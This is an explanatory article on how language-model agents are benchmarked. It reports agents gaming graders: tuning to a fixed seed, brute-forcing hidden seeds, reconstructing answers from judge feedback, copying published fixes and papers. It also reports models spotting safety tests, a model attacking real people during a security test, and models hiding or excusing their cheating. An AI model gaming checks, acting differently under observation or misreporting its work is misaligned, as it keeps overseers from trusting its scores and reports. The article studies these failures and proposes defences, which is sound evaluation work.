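A language model only produces text, so a language-model agent also needs software that turns some of that text into actions. The model writes a command, the software runs it, and the model reads the output before writing the next command. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, contrast these agents with systems such as spam filters, which give one answer to each input.

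Testers usually give the agent a fixed list of tasks. For an agent that types commands into a terminal, *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) defines a task as an instruction, an environment (usually an isolated copy of a computer system with its files and programs) and a grader, which is a script that checks the result. If all three stay the same for every agent, the task is a canned scenario.

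### A walking robot and a reused seed

*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance, gives agents at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks. An agent can submit its work to a separate judge many times during a run. The judge runs hidden tests and returns a score or other feedback, because the benchmark is meant to measure how well agents learn from experience. While building it, the developers found that some agents were learning how the judge scored their work instead of how to do the task.

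In one task, based on the BipedalWalker simulation, agents write a program that makes a two-legged robot walk over rough ground. The simulator generates the ground from a random seed, so the same seed always produces the same obstacles in the same places. The first version of the judge ran a single episode, always with the same seed. Agents could work this out and tune their programs to that one course.

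One run scored 301.5 on the judge's seed but averaged about 12 over 100 episodes on the agent's own machine. In the standard version of the simulation, a robot that crosses the whole course earns about 300 points, so the program could apparently cross the judge's course but usually failed on others.

The developers responded by scoring such tasks over several hidden seeds. Using several reduces the gain from tuning a program to one course. A program that scored 301.5 on one seed and 12 on nine others would average 41. Hiding the seeds stops the agent from practising on the same courses between submissions, but it could still slowly tune its program to them by submitting many versions and keeping the changes that raised the score. The game-playing agents that memorised 100 levels show that agents can learn even a long list of courses. A final run on seeds that have never produced feedback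 would prevent the agent from tuning its program to the courses that decide its score.

### The best of 311 attempts

Randomness caused a different problem in EdgeBench's task based on NetHack, a dungeon game in which luck plays a large part. An agent removed a fixed seed so that its scores would vary more, giving it a better chance of a very high one. The best of its 311 submissions scored 1,501, but the average was 484.

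The formula for choosing the best of many fighter agents applies here too. If all 311 submissions were equally good and their scores followed a normal distribution, the expected best score would be

$$\mu + c_{311}\,\sigma \approx 484 + 2.9\,\sigma$$

A standard deviation of about 350 points would therefore be enough to produce a best score of 1,501 by luck. This estimate is rough, since the submissions probably differed in quality and game scores rarely follow a normal distribution. A program that scored 600 every time would beat this agent's submissions on average but lose to them by 901 points if only the best score counted. To measure skill, the judge should average the score of the agent's final program over new games.

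The developers describe both cases as diagnostics from building the benchmark, not as results for any model. They revised or removed the affected tasks.

### A program tuned to its grader

In the programming game Core War, two programs called warriors share the memory of a simulated computer, and each is written to make the other crash. In one task from Terminal-Bench, a widely used set of terminal tasks, the agent has to write a warrior. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined how Claude Opus 4.8 did this task.

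The grader ran the warrior against one opponent at a time for 100 rounds, and the warrior could keep some of its memory between rounds. The agent noticed this and gave its warrior two stock strategies. The warrior alternated between them in the early rounds, recorded which won more often and used that one for the rest. The agent also tuned the warrior against the exact command the grader would run.

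An invented example shows how much this can help. Suppose one strategy wins 80% of rounds against half the opponents and 20% against the other half, and a second strategy does the reverse. A warrior that uses only one of them wins 50% of its rounds. If it instead spends the first ten rounds of a 100-round match trying both and then picks correctly, it wins 50% of those ten and 80% of the other 90, or 77% overall. It would win only about 50% if it faced a new opponent every round or had its memory wiped after each one.

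Shao and colleagues say that the score therefore rewards exploiting the grader's format more than designing one robust warrior. They suggest varying the opponents and seeds and resetting the memory between rounds. But the agent broke no explicit rule, and Core War players have long used stored results to switch strategies. The warrior would be a good entry in a tournament with the same format. The score is misleading only if somebody takes it as evidence that the warrior would do well in other formats.

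The case comes from an audit of 2,385 runs on 15 benchmarks. The team found no misleading scores in five of the sets of runs it examined, but found them in 67% of the successful runs on Frontier Science, a set of research problems. Most of the agents with misleading scores there had found the paper behind the problem and copied its solution. On Terminal-Bench, the team found them in 4 of 52 runs, but it had picked those 52 because they looked suspicious, so the result doesn't show how common misleading scores are across the benchmark.

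### Changing one assumption

An agent can also depend on the details of a fixed task without trying to exploit them. For example, it may assume that it can save files in a certain folder, and the test will never reveal this assumption if the folder is always writable. Singh and colleagues measured what happens when one such assumption no longer holds.

Their automated method starts from a task that a strong model, GPT-5.5, has solved. A model reads the successful runs and lists the assumptions behind them. Another model changes the environment so that one of those assumptions fails, perhaps by making a folder read-only. The instruction and the grader stay the same, and nobody tells the agent about the change. The team kept a changed task only if the original reference solution failed, an adapted solution worked, and GPT-5.5 solved it at least once. They also checked that the agent had dealt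 with the change in successful runs and had not exploited the grader.

Seven models attempted each version five times.

| Task set | Pairs of tasks | Average success, original | Average success, changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless Terminals | 140 | 84.1% | 53.4% |
| TB-Lite | 118 | 63.6% | 37.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 87 | 56.2% | 39.8% |

The change also altered the models' ranking. GPT-5.4-mini solved 94.5% of the original Endless Terminals tasks but 61.9% of the changed ones, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 89.4% to 74.2%. A buyer who expects the agent's surroundings to change could pick the wrong model by relying on the original scores.

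Many agents noticed that something was wrong but did not change their approach. On the Endless Terminals tasks, GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each recognised the change in about 80% of runs, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 78% and Grok-4.20 in only 47%. Telling the agents about the change in advance recovered 72% of the lost success on average, so some agents still struggled when they knew what had changed.

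Singh and colleagues tested single, curated changes in terminal tasks. They say this does not establish how reliably agents adapt to several changes at once, in very long tasks or in open-ended use. They also warn that using language models to create and check the tasks may have introduced biases.

The size of the drop also depends on how the team selected the changes. It left out harmless changes, which makes the drop larger than an average change would cause, and changes that GPT-5.5 could never handle, which makes the drop smaller. The study also does not estimate how often such changes occur in real use. If 5% of real tasks contained one and the tasks otherwise resembled Endless Terminals, average success would fall from 84.1% to 82.6%. If half did, it would fall to 68.8%.

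### When the agent suspects a test

Agents can also behave differently because they are being tested. This matters most when a tester stages a chance for the agent to do something harmful and watches whether the agent takes it. A language model may recognise that the situation is staged without anyone having intended it to, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to recognise an emissions test.

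Recent models have become much better at recognizing safety tests. Within months, Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models (Chow, 2026, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*). The Chinese models included Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*).

Suppose a model behaves well in all of 1,000 staged runs but suspects a test in 960 of them. If it might behave differently when it doesn't suspect a test, only the other 40 runs are direct evidence of how it behaves then. Even if those 40 were a random sample, they would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 7.2%, compared with 0.3% for all 1,000 runs. They are probably not a random sample, because the model may fail to suspect a test mainly in particular kinds of situations.

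A model can suspect it is being tested without acting differently. An audit by the AI company Anthropic found that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts for its model Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company says little about how large the effect was or whether it made the model behave better or worse. Without that information, a reader can't tell how much to adjust the results.

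Bad behaviour in a staged situation is still informative. During a security test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. They found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A tester therefore shouldn't dismiss a harmful action just because the model wrote that the situation was a test.

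### Hidden seeds, new variants and action records

Hidden seeds protect a test only if the agent can't recover them. Shao and colleagues probed this weakness with a task in which an agent repeatedly chose between options with uncertain rewards. One agent tried about 200,000 possible seeds until it found the one that reproduced the first round, then used it to predict the best option in every later round. It scored a perfect 1.0, compared with about 0.4 for a strategy that didn't use the seed. Testers need to draw seeds from a range far too large to search.

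Feedback can reveal hidden answers as well. If a judge reports that a guess of 10 is wrong by 3, the answer must be 7 or 13, and a second guess settles which. In an EdgeBench task about fluid flow, an agent used such feedback from more than 400 submissions to reconstruct the hidden answers. Its table of answers scored 1.000, while the best submission that modelled the physics scored 0.165. The developers now limit submissions and give less detailed feedback on tasks with this weakness. These limits also give an honest agent less to learn from, which is a drawback in a benchmark about learning from feedback.

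New variants of a test make memorised solutions less useful, but agents can sometimes exploit them in the same way as the original. Some coding tests are built from problems that programmers have already fixed in public. In one such test, an agent downloaded the project's public history, found the fix and copied the relevant files. If the tester replaced the task with one based on another recent fix, an agent could do the same thing. The tester would have to remove the clues that identify the project or block access to its history.

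Developers can also train on the variants. Singh and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 8,000 ordinary tasks, and it solved 11.1% of the changed Endless Terminals tasks. When they replaced half the training tasks with changed ones, it solved 27.6%, with almost no loss on the originals. The training and test tasks were different, so the model had not just memorised solutions. But the same automated method produced the changes in both, and on TB-Lite the score rose only from 2.7% to 4.1%. Some of the larger gain may come from familiarity with the kinds of change the method tends to make.

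Reading the record of an agent's actions can reveal a shortcut that nobody anticipated and distinguish agents with equal scores. Cherep and colleagues give the example of robot controllers that apply either full power or none. These controllers match ordinary ones on standard benchmarks, but their movements could damage a real machine.

The volume of records makes them difficult to search, so Shao and colleagues used a language model and checked its results against 53 runs that people had labelled. The model found 29 of the 38 runs in which the agent had copied a source, and wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 in which the agent had worked out the answer. It is useful for finding cases to examine, but it missed about a quarter of the runs that involved copying.

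Asking the agent whether it cheated is less reliable. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested tried to cheat in some of its cybersecurity runs. When asked afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating. AISI's staff review the transcripts by hand before publishing capability results. This takes time, and AISI acknowledges that its methods may work less well as models improve. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), pre-release tests indicate that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are already weakening.

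### Keeping some tasks fixed

A fixed set is still the simplest way to compare models released months apart. EdgeBench compares them on the same 18 tasks, chosen because the models scored about equally on their first attempts. The average improvement over two hours of work was roughly eight times as large for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, as for GPT-5-Codex, released in September 2025.

The comparison becomes less reliable if later models have trained on the tasks. ByteDance has published 51 of EdgeBench's 134 tasks, which lets other researchers inspect and repeat the tests but also lets developers train models on them. If a new model improves much more on the published tasks than on similar unpublished ones, such training is a likely reason.

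Singh and colleagues also needed fixed tasks to measure the effect of changing them. Grok-4.20 solved 71.9% of the original Endless Terminals tasks but only 35.5% of the changed ones, in which an assumption failed. Without the original score, the lower score could have meant that Grok-4.20 was bad at terminal work.
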